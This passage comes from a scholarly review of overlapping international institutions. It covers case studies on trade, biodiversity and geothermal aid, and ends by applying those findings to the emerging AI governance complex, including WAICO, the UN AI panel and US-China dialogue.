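Nobody has counted how often overlapping institutions come to divide their work. The direct evidence consists of Gehring and Faude's two cases and Pratt's documents on terrorism, with limited support from Africa. Partial specialisation is probably fairly common where the same governments belong to both institutions and one is clearly stronger. A clean separation of tasks looks much rarer. Even for trade in genetically modified crops, both institutions still deal with risk assessment.

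Some order that looks spontaneous may also be deliberate. *Ordering global governance complexes*, a study of civil aviation, examines how states reduce conflict by dissolving institutions, merging them or changing their mandates. The 1944 convention that founded the International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, required its members to leave two older aviation treaties, from 1919 and 1928. A researcher comparing the field in 1930 and 1950 would find much less overlap in 1950 because governments had abolished it.

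How long institutions take to divide the work depends on what is measured. The topics of policy documents can shift within two years. Negotiators took about four years to write the Biosafety Protocol, and the WTO ruling came ten years after those talks began. A study that covers only the first few years after a new institution appears will therefore tend to record the harm from the conflict but none of the benefit from the settlement.

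Governments can also undo specialisation, as the United States did when it moved patents from WIPO into the trade talks. Gehring and Faude believe that a new division of labour followed, in which the WTO accommodated public health concerns. The proposal for a pandemic waiver then reopened the dispute. A division of labour seems to last as long as the main governments prefer it to renewed conflict, and a new technology or an emergency can change that preference.

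No study yet measures functional differentiation across several regime complexes and relates it to changes in behaviour or in the underlying problem. Gehring and Faude show that rules became more compatible, which is output, but not that countries assess modified crops more carefully or that more patients get medicine as a result. Pratt's work on terrorism measures what organisations write about but does not relate it to attacks or arrests. The result on election monitors concerns a change in national politics, but the monitors all do the same job.

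## Comparative case studies across policy areas

Schmidtke and Hofmann compare whole regime complexes, but they rely on judgement instead of measurement. They combined 15 case studies from ENSURED, a European research project on global governance, with a review of the academic literature, and rated how complexity affects governance in five broad areas. They conclude that complexity is neither good nor bad in itself, and argue that its effect depends on how far the institutions form a hierarchy and how far powerful states agree.

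### Ratings for five areas

For output, they ask whether a complex makes enough decisions, quickly enough and with enough ambition. For outcome, they ask whether governments, companies and implementing agencies change their behaviour to match those decisions. They leave out impact because it is very hard to trace a change in the underlying problem to several organisations at once, and few researchers have tried.

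The case studies judge each policy area as a whole because one organisation may do less while others do more. The World Bank used to be the main multilateral development lender, but 27 multilateral banks now share the work, so counting only the World Bank's projects would miss much of the output.

| Area | Architecture | Powerful states aligned? | Effect on output | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
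| Trade and inequality | Fragmented | No | Enhances | Mixed |
| Climate and biodiversity | Strong hierarchy | Somewhat | Mixed | Mixed |
| Global health | Some coordination | Somewhat | Enhances | Undermines |
| Migration and human rights | Fragmented | No | Mixed | Undermines |
| Digitalisation | Fragmented | No | Undermines | Undermines |

Regime complexity improves output in two policy areas but doesn't improve outcome in any. Schmidtke and Hofmann find that having more organisations tends to produce more decisions, and faster ones, but with less ambition. Outcome suffers because governments can pick the rules that suit them. Forestry, which has no column of its own in their table, is an exception, as greater complexity raised ambition there, and timber-exporting countries and firms began to follow common procedures.

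Banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis is one of the clearest successes of regime complexes. The G20 set the direction, and the Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee, which bring together national financial authorities, quickly produced ambitious rules.

### How well the explanation fits the ratings

If hierarchy and agreement decide the effect, climate should do best. It has a recognised centre in the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, and most leading states still accept both. But trade, which is fragmented and politically divided, has a better rating for output and the same rating for outcome. Counting "enhances" as 1, "mixed" as 0 and "undermines" as −1 gives these averages:

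| Areas | Output | Outcome | Rule stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and health | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Trade, migration and digitalisation | 0 | −0.67 | −1 |

The differences in output and outcome go in the expected direction, but they are tiny for such a rough scale. If health's output were rated "mixed" instead of "enhances", the difference in output would disappear.

Rule stability, meaning that states go on accepting the same core rules, fits the explanation much better. Schmidtke and Hofmann count it as part of a complex's robustness, not its effectiveness. However, the fit comes partly from their definitions. They call a complex fragmented if, among other things, its organisations promote conflicting standards, and they consider rules unstable when states turn to forums with conflicting rules.

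Ambition also counts unevenly in the output ratings. Trade and health both get the top rating despite low ambition, whereas climate gets only "mixed" because its ambition varies. A consistent standard would raise climate's rating or lower the other two. Trade is also confusing because its new agreements are described as less ambitious in the table, but as going beyond what WTO negotiations could deliver in the text.

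Schmidtke and Hofmann's rating of migration as a case where complexity undermines the outcome is harder to accept. In 2018 governments adopted two UN compacts, one on migration and one on refugees, which have had little practical effect on national policy and so have done little harm. Governments that insisted on non-binding texts would probably have refused to join a strong world migration organisation, so the effect of complexity may well be close to zero.

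Settling this would require comparing each field with the same field under a single institution, and none of the ratings rests on such a comparison. The rating for trade depends heavily on how trade would have fared under a single institution. Agreements among smaller groups clearly add decisions compared with a deadlocked WTO. But if those agreements weakened support for WTO talks, as Davis argued, they may have caused some of the deadlock.

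### Separating hierarchy from agreement

Powerful states are divided in all three fragmented areas and partly aligned in the other two, so these five areas cannot show whether hierarchy or agreement matters more, or whether both matter.

Some of the supporting examples have the same problem. During the Greek debt crisis, the IMF, the European Commission and the European Central Bank set joint conditions for lending to Greece. Schmidtke and Hofmann cite this case as evidence both that political alignment keeps rules stable and that hierarchy improves compliance "even amid internal disagreements". Banking regulation after 2008 likewise had both a clear centre and a strong consensus.

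The material on finance contains a better comparison. The bodies that wrote the banking rules later took up cryptocurrency, on which powerful states disagreed more, and they moved more slowly and with less ambition. The arrangement of institutions had presumably changed much less than the politics, which suggests that agreement among powerful states has an effect of its own. The comparison is imperfect because cryptocurrency was also newer and less familiar to regulators. Coordination still seems to have been useful, because common standards and monitoring helped raise compliance even there.

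The trade case suggests that disagreement among states can also destroy a hierarchy. The WTO was the central trade institution until its negotiations collapsed and its dispute system broke down. If this happens often, a study that treats disagreement and hierarchy as independent causes will overstate the effect of hierarchy. Clark's finding that lenders cooperate more when their leading members are aligned supports this concern.

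Staffing, which the table leaves out, may matter as well. The UN Human Rights Council coped with scattered and unpredictable funding because it had a fairly strong permanent staff. The Financial Stability Board and the Basel Committee are successful but rely heavily on staff on loan, which makes them vulnerable in a crisis.

Schmidtke and Hofmann advise the European Union to negotiate agreements that give one organisation the lead on each topic. If hierarchy has its own effect, such agreements could help even when governments are at odds, but if it mostly reflects agreement among governments, they may last only until the next serious quarrel. A simple first step towards finding out would be to rate the 15 original cases separately, since some may combine a clear hierarchy with divided states, or an unclear hierarchy with states that agree.

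### Geothermal power in Indonesia and the Philippines

Ratings of whole policy areas reveal little about how an international institution gets a government to act. In *Governing Energy Transitions*, Chelminski (2025) examines this more closely by following one technology in two countries: geothermal power, which generates electricity from underground heat. The regime complex that promotes it includes development banks, national aid agencies, UN bodies, the International Renewable Energy Agency and private networks. No binding treaty on clean energy guides these organizations.

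*Conceptualizing Regime Complex Effectiveness* (Chelminski, 2025), the theory chapter of the book, defines an effective complex as one that meets its aims or deals with the problems that led to its creation. Chelminski looks for effectiveness in reformed laws, lower barriers to investment and growth in generating capacity. These are mostly measures of outcome, and more geothermal capacity does not prove that emissions fell, because a country can build coal plants at the same time. As Chelminski acknowledges, the definition is also awkward for a regime complex, whose members seldom share a single set of goals.

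The two countries are suited to comparison because both lie on the Pacific's volcanic Ring of Fire, moved from dictatorship to democracy, have serious problems with corruption, and have received large amounts of geothermal aid. Yet Indonesia, which has the more developed economy and far more geothermal potential, has used much less of it.

| | Indonesia | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated geothermal potential | 23.6 GW | 4 GW |
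| Installed capacity | 2.6 GW | 1.95 GW |
| Share of potential developed | 11% | 49% |
| Geothermal aid | Nearly $16 billion | About $7.5 billion |
| Energy security | High | Low |
| Political will for an energy transition | Low | High |

Indonesia has developed a smaller share of its geothermal potential than the Philippines, though it has had more capacity in total since 2018. The Philippines received about $1.9 billion in aid per gigawatt of potential, and Indonesia received about $0.7 billion. Much of Indonesia's undeveloped potential is on islands far from the main centres of demand, and projects to connect them by undersea cable have stalled. Even a very determined Indonesian government might therefore have developed a smaller share.

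Chelminski traces three mechanisms. The "utility modifier" changes what an action costs or earns, as when a development bank lends money for exploratory drilling that private firms consider too risky. Social learning changes how officials understand a problem. Capacity building trains the people who write the rules and run the plants. When nobody is in charge, however, some countries may get less money than others, rival experts may give contradictory advice, and training may leave gaps.

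Chelminski made three month-long research trips, conducted about 150 interviews and examined aid records and policy documents. The main method was process tracing, which means reconstructing a sequence of events and looking for evidence that each step led to the next. Many of the interview questions asked how international support had helped remove barriers, which may have encouraged people to recall the help more than the hindrance. Chelminski tried to limit this bias by also asking open-ended questions.

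The Philippines had little fuel of its own when the 1973 oil crisis hit. The government turned to geothermal power, and foreign money and expertise helped the country become the world's second-largest producer. Growth later levelled off. Indonesia exported oil and gained from high prices, so it had much less reason to develop geothermal power quickly.

*Indonesia's Slow Geothermal Evolution* (Chelminski, 2025) describes a long delay between passing a law and implementing it. In 2003 Irwan Prayitno, who chaired the energy commission in Indonesia's parliament, pushed through a law that ended the state oil company's monopoly on geothermal power and opened exploration to private bidders. The government did not implement it until 2007, when sharply rising oil prices gave ministers a reason to do so. International support and a suitable law were evidently not enough while oil and gas remained the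 priority.

International institutions also hindered geothermal development. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, the IMF's loans came with pressure to make public spending more transparent. The government responded by halting projects that involved state companies and private investors, which stalled investment. The World Bank and the Asian Development Bank supported a rapid transfer of power to more than 500 districts, which helped reduce corruption and improve accountability but slowed renewable energy projects. Both banks belong to the complex that promotes clean energy, so institutions within it were removing some barriers to geothermal power while helping to create others.

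Reform became easier when local interests had something to gain. A 2014 geothermal law moved control of tenders from local governments to the central government and gave local governments a production bonus in return. Installed capacity grew by nearly 80 per cent between 2010 and 2020. Chelminski concludes that money, advice and training work best together but achieve little unless domestic interests come to support the change.

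The comparison between countries cannot fully establish this, because political will and energy security vary together. The Philippines had low energy security and high political will, while Indonesia had the opposite. Changes within each country help somewhat. Indonesia's interest in geothermal power grew after it became a net importer of oil. But geology could also explain the levelling off in the Philippines, since developers had already used most of the best sites. Political will is also hard to observe apart from its results. If a researcher infers it from the plants a government built, it cannot explain why the government built them.

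A larger difficulty is that all three mechanisms could work without a regime complex, since one large donor could lend the money, give the advice and train the engineers. An earlier article by Chelminski describes them as mechanisms of climate finance. The timing also makes it hard to attribute expansion to the number of institutions. The Philippines expanded fastest before the International Renewable Energy Agency and several other clean energy bodies existed and stagnated after they appeared, while Indonesia stagnated before they appeared and expanded fastest afterwards.

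The interviews with donor agencies come closer to testing the effect of complexity itself. Chelminski found little formal coordination beyond occasional joint projects. Agencies sometimes shared lists of what they had funded but did not agree on who would tackle which barrier. Training often went to junior officials who had no authority to apply what they learned. This fits the pessimists' description of fragmentation, although its effect on the number of power plants built is unknown. Chelminski recommends more coordination and notes that it would require a central agency with real authority. Neither country had one, so the cases cannot show whether it would have worked better. Chelminski also limits the framework to fields where development aid is important, because the three mechanisms matter less in countries that do not receive aid.

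### Biodiversity treaties and national policy

In geothermal power, international institutions mostly offered money and advice. Biodiversity treaties, by contrast, impose obligations on governments, and national ministries often have to reconcile several sets at once.

Morin and Orsini (2013) propose a hopeful model in which denser regime complexes and more coherent national policies encourage each other. A government that coordinates its ministries will instruct its negotiators to connect related treaties. Denser connections between treaties then bring together the people who follow them, and these people press governments to be consistent. *Policy coherency and regime complexes* (2013) applies the idea to genetic resources and distinguishes four kinds of policy coherence, from "erratic" to "systemic".

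*Regime complexes and national policy coherence* (Velazquez Gomar, Stringer and Paavola, 2014) examines a group of biodiversity treaties and how governments in Latin America and the Caribbean carried them out. The group includes the Biodiversity Convention and treaties on wetlands, endangered species and migratory animals. The study found that coordination among the treaties advanced faster than coordination within countries, and that the links between the two levels were too weak to close the gap.

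The article grew out of a doctoral thesis, Velázquez Gomar (2013), *Co-evolution of regime complexes and national policy coherence*, which used interviews with officials and practitioners as well as documents. The thesis found that global and national arrangements had developed in similar ways, which partly supports Morin and Orsini. But the treaties influenced the governments, and there was no clear sign that better national coordination improved the treaties.

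The connections between treaties gave governments some help, so overlap did not simply hamper national policy. A lag is also weak evidence of harm, because treaty secretariats can agree on a joint programme at one meeting, while a government may need new staff, a budget and the consent of several ministries. Nearly every country in the region belongs to several of these treaties, which leaves almost no countries without overlap for comparison.

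Chambers (2008), in *Interlinkages and the effectiveness of multilateral environmental agreements*, is more optimistic about what can be done at the international level and presents stronger links between treaties as a way to make them more effective. Both case studies concern plant genetic resources. One examines the Biodiversity Convention alongside the FAO's plant treaty, and the other examines how both relate to TRIPS. This comparison is useful because the subject stays the same while the treaties' aims move further apart, but the cases are hardly independent because they share two of their three treaties. Chambers's framework concerns legal effectiveness, which is not a direct measure of what ministries and farmers do.

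The Latin American evidence suggests that better links between treaties will not be enough where national ministries lack the means to act on them. Velázquez Gomar's thesis supports targeted measures within existing structures rather than institutional reform. That may be sensible, but the thesis had no reformed system to compare with the existing one.

More coherent policy would not guarantee success. *Does policy coherence make national implementation of global sustainability agendas more successful?* (Dzebo, Shawoo and Browne, 2025) attributes success and failure to political dynamics, institutional barriers and competing interests. Incoherent policy can do damage, as when conflicting priorities in the European Union and Ghana contributed to overfishing. But coherent policy could do damage too, if a government coordinated its ministries around favouring the fishing industry.

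### Tracing a process and running a regression

Indonesia's geothermal law dates from 2003, but Chelminski's sequence shows that the government did not apply it for four years. A regression that counted the law as present from 2003 would include those years, which could make such laws appear to have little effect. Process tracing can reveal this kind of mistake because it examines the steps between a cause and its supposed effect. It can also establish which came first, which helps rule out explanations that reverse cause and effect.

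It is much weaker at showing whether a step was necessary. Suppose that 50 countries receive geothermal training and 50 similar countries do not, and that 20 in each group build plants. A researcher who visited one of the trained countries that built plants might correctly find that trainees designed them, that officials praised the course and that events happened in the right order. But only a comparison of the two groups would show that the training made no difference to the number of countries that built plants, perhaps because the untrained countries hired foreign engineers.

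Regressions estimate how large an effect is and how much it varies, which a comparison of two countries cannot do. But they require enough comparable cases and measures of the right things. Regime complexes are few and connected to each other, and researchers have no agreed measure of hierarchy or alignment that covers many of them.

Case studies and regressions are most useful when researchers use each to check the other's weak point. The African trade regressions, for example, linked shared agreements to an implausibly large rise in trade. A researcher could take one pair of countries in the data, such as Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and ask exporters and customs officers whether anyone had used the agreement. If few had, the extra trade probably had other causes.

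## What the findings can and cannot predict for AI

In 2023 three co-founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The UN Secretary-General soon supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted a regime complex, with several institutions in each of several functional areas. That prediction has held so far. Researchers have begun to describe this complex but have barely studied whether it works.

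### More than a hundred institutions

Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made the first systematic map of the AI regime complex in *The emerging regime complex for artificial intelligence* (2025). Guey, Bougault and colleagues build on it in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). They write that the map covers more than a hundred institutions, which are concentrated in Europe, have no hierarchy and are only weakly differentiated by function. Geith's *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper that seems to be an earlier version of the 2025 paper, covers 2015 to 2024. It describes the complex by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, or roughly how many institutions there are, how much they differ, how closely they connect and whether some defer to others.

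Henning and Pratt expect a regime complex to change state behaviour least when its institutions have no hierarchy and perform similar tasks. But whether tasks count as similar depends on how finely researchers divide them. Suppose one body tests AI models for dangerous abilities and another writes standards for such tests. Researchers who treat "safety" as a single category would say the two bodies perform similar tasks, while those who separate testing from standard-setting would call them specialists.

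The map describes how institutions are arranged and does not measure their effects. It would look the same whether a hundred loosely connected bodies left companies free to do as they like or together covered most of the risks. It does fill a gap that Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) had pointed out in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: political scientists had studied uses of AI more than the international rules for it. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, also compares AI with other policy issues and draws implications for effectiveness. Because the chapter's evidence on AI only describes institutions, those implications depend on how similar the other issues are to AI.

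### Where China's new organisation fits

Guey and colleagues coded fifteen prominent AI instruments and institutions in June 2026, mainly to locate one of them. China had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year earlier. The researchers scored how widely each instrument admits members, from 0 for a club to 1 for universal membership. They also gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Finally, they scored each text's emphasis on various principles at 0, 0.5 or 1, and combined five of those scores:

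Orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

WAICO scores +2 and the European Union's AI Act −2. Averaging the scores by group gives this picture:

| Group | Instruments | Average orientation | Average organisational machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and like-minded | 8 | −1.2 | 3.4 |
| UN and UNESCO | 2 | +0.5 | 3.0 |
| African Union, ASEAN and BRICS | 3 | +1.2 | 1.7 |
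| China-led | 2 | +1.8 | 1.0 |

Only WAICO and a 2023 Chinese declaration combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. Guey and colleagues conclude that a second pole is forming in AI governance and that WAICO is the first organisation meant to anchor it.

The gap WAICO is supposed to fill is narrower than it sounds. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also open to every state and scores +1, which is below the 2023 declaration by only half a point, the smallest possible difference on the scale. Guey and colleagues did not test whether a second coder would give the same scores. They also scored WAICO from a founding statement but several others from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific.

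On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By 9 November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, but the organisation was still being set up (曹 and 孙 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

Guey and colleagues had listed three expectations that would count for or against their reading: members would come mostly from developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, entry would involve no test of values, and membership would overlap little with the Global Partnership on AI. Mostly advanced economies launched that group in 2020 around shared democratic values. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela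 among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. This list mostly fits the expectations, although Brazil and Serbia also belong to the Global Partnership. These were fairly safe predictions, because reports of which regions China had invited were already circulating when Guey and colleagues made them. They also concern who joins WAICO, so they could hold even if it never did anything.

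### The UN bodies and the talks between Washington and Beijing

The UN's newest contributions are a scientific panel and an annual meeting of governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, warns that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Days later, governments, companies and campaigners met in Geneva for the two-day Global Dialogue on AI Governance, previewed in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

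New co-chairs are preparing the second Dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that they use the panel's work to guide the consultations and the meeting's structure. That would create a small division of labour, in which the panel assesses the evidence and the Dialogue discusses what to do about it.

Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that a well-balanced scientific panel can spur collective action. He cites climate change and biodiversity as evidence. But biodiversity is a discouraging precedent. It has had a scientific panel since 2012, and in 2025 Kim and Bridgewater still described environmental treaties as paralysed.

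The United States and China are also talking directly. They held talks on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Within days they announced a regular dialogue, with the next session due by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News (2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the United States had tightened its limits on advanced AI chip exports to China just before the meeting (BigGo Finance 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*).

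This makes political alignment hard to code. The two governments are opponents on chips, but both seem to want a way to contact each other when an AI system causes an emergency. A single rating for AI as a whole would hide that difference.

### Forecasts and what would count against them

Evidence from other fields suggests several forecasts if hierarchy stays weak, many institutions keep doing similar work, and the leading powers stay divided on most of it.

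| Forecast | Main basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many decisions | More bodies brought more decisions in trade and health | The number of bodies grows for several years, but new AI agreements become rarer |
| Low ambition | Trade and health; soft law spreads between treaties more easily than hard law | The United States and China both accept binding limits that their developers had resisted |
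| Uneven compliance | Governments can pick the rules that suit them | Countries in rival groups carry out similar rules to a similar extent |
| More new institutions and more regime shifting | Henning and Pratt's type without hierarchy or specialisation | Dissatisfied states spend several years reforming existing bodies and found no rivals |
| Slow, partial division of labour | Modified crops, counterterrorism | Bodies give up overlapping tasks within two or three years, or still have not done so after ten |

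The forecast that AI governance will produce many decisions conflicts with the most relevant case, digitalisation, where Schmidtke and Hofmann rated complexity as undermining output. Their rating covers speed and ambition as well as quantity, so it might reflect a large number of weak texts. But a forecast based on digitalisation rather than on trade and health would have to be for poor output overall.

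Early signs about ambition are easy to over-interpret. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights opened for signature in September 2024. The European Union ratified it in May 2026, while Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland had signed but not ratified. Slow ratification is normal (the Kyoto Protocol took about seven years to enter into force), so this is weak evidence that governments are agreeing to more than they carry out. A better test is whether ratification requires a country to change anything. It may require little change from the European Union, which already had its AI Act.

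The forecast of "uneven compliance" can't be tested until the term is defined, because almost any set of countries will comply unevenly to some extent. A researcher could choose ten obligations that appear in both Western and Chinese-led texts, such as reporting serious incidents, and measure how many countries in each group carry them out. If "uneven" meant a gap of at least 20 percentage points, a gap of five would count against the forecast, even if compliance were low in both groups.

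WAICO's founding fits the forecast that new institutions will form, but it can't be used to test that forecast because it was known before anyone made the forecast.

The effect of competition will also depend largely on what the institutions offer. In Pratt's model, competition raises standards when governments want a strict institution's approval and lowers them when the institutions are interchangeable. A safety certificate could work like an election monitor's approval if buyers and insurers trust strict certifiers more. Training courses and cheap access to computing power are more like development loans, which are worth the same whoever provides them. WAICO plans to focus on cooperation and capacity building for developing countries, so it might compete with other donors long before it competes over rules.

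If open conflict comes, the motive behind it may matter more than the overlap. In Kreuder-Sonnen and colleagues' model, a government that used a WAICO text to attack another body's rules would tend to fragment the order further. Guey and colleagues think developing countries are more likely to use WAICO as a caucus, agreeing on a position there before taking it to the UN. Disputes would then be more likely to end in a joint rule. The first few disputes should show which of these is closer to the truth.

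### One area out of two

The forecast about compliance rests on only two areas in Schmidtke and Hofmann's synthesis, migration and trade. They are the only areas, apart from digital governance, in which the institutions are fragmented and the powerful states divided. Complexity undermined the outcome in migration and had a mixed effect in trade. Digital governance is excluded because it includes AI, and a forecast shouldn't use its own subject as evidence.

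Let *p* be the share of all such areas in which complexity undermines the outcome. A uniform prior treats every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely before looking at the evidence. The chance of getting one harmful case and one other case is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at one half and falls to zero at both ends. Scaling it so that the total probability is 1 gives:

Density = 6*p*(1 − *p*)

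Probability that the share is below *p* = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

This probability reaches 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.14 and 95 per cent when *p* is about 0.86. The 90 per cent interval between those values is so wide that harm could be either rare or the usual result.

| Evidence | Areas with harm | 90% interval for *p* |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.05 to 0.95 |
| Trade and migration, as rated | 1 of 2 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
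| The same, if complexity did no harm in migration | 0 of 2 | 0.02 to 0.63 |
| Trade, migration and digitalisation | 2 of 3 | 0.25 to 0.90 |
| Twenty invented areas | 10 of 20 | 0.33 to 0.67 |

With two cases, the interval is only slightly narrower than it would be with no evidence. Changing one debatable rating, for migration, lowers the upper end from 0.86 to 0.63. Even twenty areas would leave a wide interval, and there may not be twenty areas of international politics that are comparable to AI and separate from one another.

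The calculation also generously assumes that the ratings are correct, that the areas are independent and that AI belongs to the same population as trade and migration. Other studies add information, such as the data set by Fuß and colleagues, which codes 78 conflicts. But that data set records how disputes end and provides little evidence on whether governments or companies comply, so a researcher can't simply add its conflicts to the count.

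### Why the findings may not carry over

Selection will be a problem in studies of AI governance, as it is in other fields. Suppose that in 2030 a researcher finds weaker safety rules in WAICO's member countries than in those of the Global Partnership. WAICO might have encouraged weak rules, but its members may also have had fewer laws, regulators and AI companies before they joined. The Global Partnership makes shared values a condition of membership, so its members already differed from other countries when they joined.

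The cases are also less independent than they look. The WTO features in the research on trade agreements, vaccine patents, plant genes and modified crops. A change of government in Washington can affect climate, health and trade institutions within the same year. Five policy areas affected by the same shock provide much less evidence than five affected by separate shocks.

Some researchers doubt that the theory applies to the most dangerous uses of AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that regime complexity describes commercial AI reasonably well, because standards bodies, regulators and ethics boards all deal with the same products. It places military and strategic AI in opposed security blocs that aren't trying to govern a shared problem, with American chip controls on one side and China's drive for self-sufficiency on the other. This is a fair objection to applying findings from areas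 such as fisheries to these uses of AI. The US-China incident channel weakens the objection somewhat, since it would give both rivals a common institution and a shared problem to manage. If the channel stays unused in a crisis, the objection will look much stronger.

Measurement is another difficulty. Haftel and Lenz's overlap score requires organisations with a list of members, and many AI institutions are summits, voluntary codes or networks. If all 38 of WAICO's founders are UN members, the membership half of the directed score would be 1 for WAICO and 38 ÷ 193, or about 0.2, for the UN. No comparable score can be calculated for the Bletchley summit of 2023 or the EU's AI Act. Outcome measures carry over even less well. Customs offices record trade and satellites help estimate air pollution, but much of what matters in AI happens inside a few companies, which may not report a failed safety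 test to anybody. The share of governments that have passed an AI law would be easy to count, but it would not show whether the laws had changed what companies do, just as a country can file its pollution reports on time while its ships go on dumping oil.

The AI complex also changes much faster than those in other fields. Institutions elsewhere have taken years to adjust to each other, about a decade in the case of modified crops, and the effects of overlap on African organisations also built up slowly. WAICO, the UN panel and the Global Dialogue all appeared after the period that Geith's conference paper covers, so its map of the complex was out of date within two years. Institutions could still be settling who handles one generation of AI systems after companies have replaced it. According to Xinhua, the UN panel has warned more generally that governments that wait for clear evidence may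 get it too late to use it.

Fast technological change might also help institutions divide the work. Those with young mandates and small staffs have less to defend, and Pratt found that strong bureaucracies divide the work less. But nobody has shown that institutions divide work faster when technology changes faster.

The most serious limit concerns rare disasters. Nearly every study of regime complexes estimates an average: average trade, average particle pollution, the usual result of a dispute. Suppose that one arrangement of AI institutions leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and another leaves 0.2 per cent but deals better with everyday harms such as fraud. Over 30 years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe is:

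0.999³⁰ ≈ 97% with the first arrangement

0.998³⁰ ≈ 94% with the second

A researcher who observed both for 30 years would most likely see no catastrophe under either and would conclude that the second was better, even though its risk of catastrophe is twice as high. Average compliance rates can mislead in a similar way. If nine out of ten developers follow a safety rule, the rate is high, but the tenth may be building the most dangerous system.

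### Whether AI needs a central institution

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, used the history of other regimes to compare a single global body with many separate ones. They argue that a central body would have more power and lower costs, but would be slow to create, brittle, and would struggle to combine wide membership with strict rules. They think that forum shopping and policy coordination could favour either arrangement. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be better than fragmentation, but a badly designed one could be worse and hard to get rid of.

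They define a regime complex as three or more regimes with overlapping members that cause potentially problematic interactions. This definition biases the comparison slightly, because institutions that worked together smoothly would not count as a complex.

Cihon and colleagues' main example of a central body's power is the WTO. Negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules, and the drafters of the Biosafety Protocol seem to have worked around it too. By contrast, no central authority could stop the ozone treaty from encouraging refrigerants that warm the climate, a contradiction that took decades to fix. So a central body can have influence well beyond its own subject. But the collapse of the WTO's appeals court suggests that this influence lasts only while the strongest members want it. Cihon and colleagues partly concede this when they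 suggest that the IMF, the World Bank and the WTO may have "simply manifested state power in institutional form". The willingness of the strongest states to support a central body for AI is in doubt.

The premise about cost is plausible but largely untested. Cihon and colleagues note that each AI body must hire machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and that campaign groups cannot afford to attend meetings all over the world. Studies in other fields seldom measured such costs, and the null result for health donors is weak evidence either way.

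Cihon and colleagues support their claim about slowness with two rounds of trade talks. In 1947 it took 19 countries 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 per cent. From 1986 it took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38 per cent. Both rounds took place under the same trade agreement, and the later one also covered patents and created the WTO, so the comparison mostly shows that more parties and more subjects slow a negotiation down. The WHO's long struggle over pathogen sharing is a closer parallel to a universal AI body, and the banking rules after 2008 show that a small group of regulators can act quickly when they agree. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that only networked, distributed governance can respond to the pace of AI. The evidence supports the weaker claim that small groups tend to produce texts sooner. WAICO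 took only a year from announcement to signature, so even an organisation open to every state can start quickly if membership carries few obligations.

The appeals court also supports the premise about brittleness, since one member was able to disable it. Cihon and colleagues add that a decentralised complex would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once. This may understate the risk for AI, because many of the institutions depend on the same few governments and companies, and a serious break between the United States and China could affect most of them together. Losing one institution could also be enough for a disaster, for example if the only body able to inspect a certain kind of AI system lost access to it.

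The evidence is mixed on whether agreements with fewer members are stricter. Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the United States later left. If smaller groups could avoid such compromises, fragmented areas should contain some demanding agreements. Banking regulation and forestry do, but Schmidtke and Hofmann found mostly low ambition in trade and health. Small groups seem to adopt stricter rules when their members already agree, but being small does not make them agree.

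Cihon and colleagues believe that success in forum shopping depends on power and that the United States has led most of the successful moves. In the conflicts in the data set by Fuß and colleagues, however, the strongest party came out ahead less than half the time. Cihon and colleagues' view probably holds better for moving whole subjects to another forum, as with patents in the 1980s, than for winning individual disputes.

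Cihon and colleagues note that trade agreements coalesced into the WTO without an initial plan, but only after decades. Gehring and Faude's cases and Pratt's documents also point to some self-organisation, usually partial. The premise that institutions can coordinate without a central plan therefore has reasonable support, but the process may be too slow if the risks from AI grow within a few years, which would favour centralisation. The case for waiting is stronger if nobody yet knows what a central body should do. A possible compromise is to centralise one well-understood task, such as incident reporting, and leave the rest alone, which is close to the modular design that Cihon and colleagues suggest. LawAI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance* also warns that many proposals are too static to survive changes in AI, international law and politics. None of these studies has compared a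 modular design with a fixed one.

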